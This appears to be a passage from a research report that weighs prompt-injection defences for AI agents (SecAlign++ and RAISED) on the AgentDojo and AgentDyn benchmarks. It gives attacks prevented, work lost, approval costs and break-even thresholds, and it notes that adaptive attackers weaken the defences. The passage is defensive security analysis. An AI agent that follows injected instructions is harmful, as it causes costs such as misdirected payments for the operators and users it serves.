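| Defence and benchmark | Attacks prevented per 1,000 tasks | Lost work per 1,000 tasks | Worth using if a successful attack costs more than |
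|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign++, *AgentDojo* | 0.38 | $360 | $940 |
| RAISED, *AgentDojo* | 0.39 | $50 | $130 |
| SecAlign++, AgentDyn | 0.52 | $805 | $1,540 |
| RAISED, AgentDyn | 0.52 | $85 | $160 |

The attack rate is the least certain input. If only 1 task in 100,000 contains an attack, every threshold in the last column is 100 times higher. The success rates come from fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the defence would reduce its benefit. If RAISED let through 20% of attacks on *AgentDojo* instead of 1%, its threshold on that benchmark would double to about $260.

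The cost of a defence also includes the time people spend on approvals. If a defence adds one 20-second approval per task and the approver is paid $30 an hour, the approvals cost about $167 per 1,000 tasks. That is more than three times the value of the work lost with RAISED on *AgentDojo*.

A single average for *L* can mislead when an agent has several tools. A false calendar entry might waste a few minutes, while a misdirected payment could cost thousands of dollars. An operator could repeat the calculation for each tool, require a strict check before payments and let the agent add calendar entries freely.
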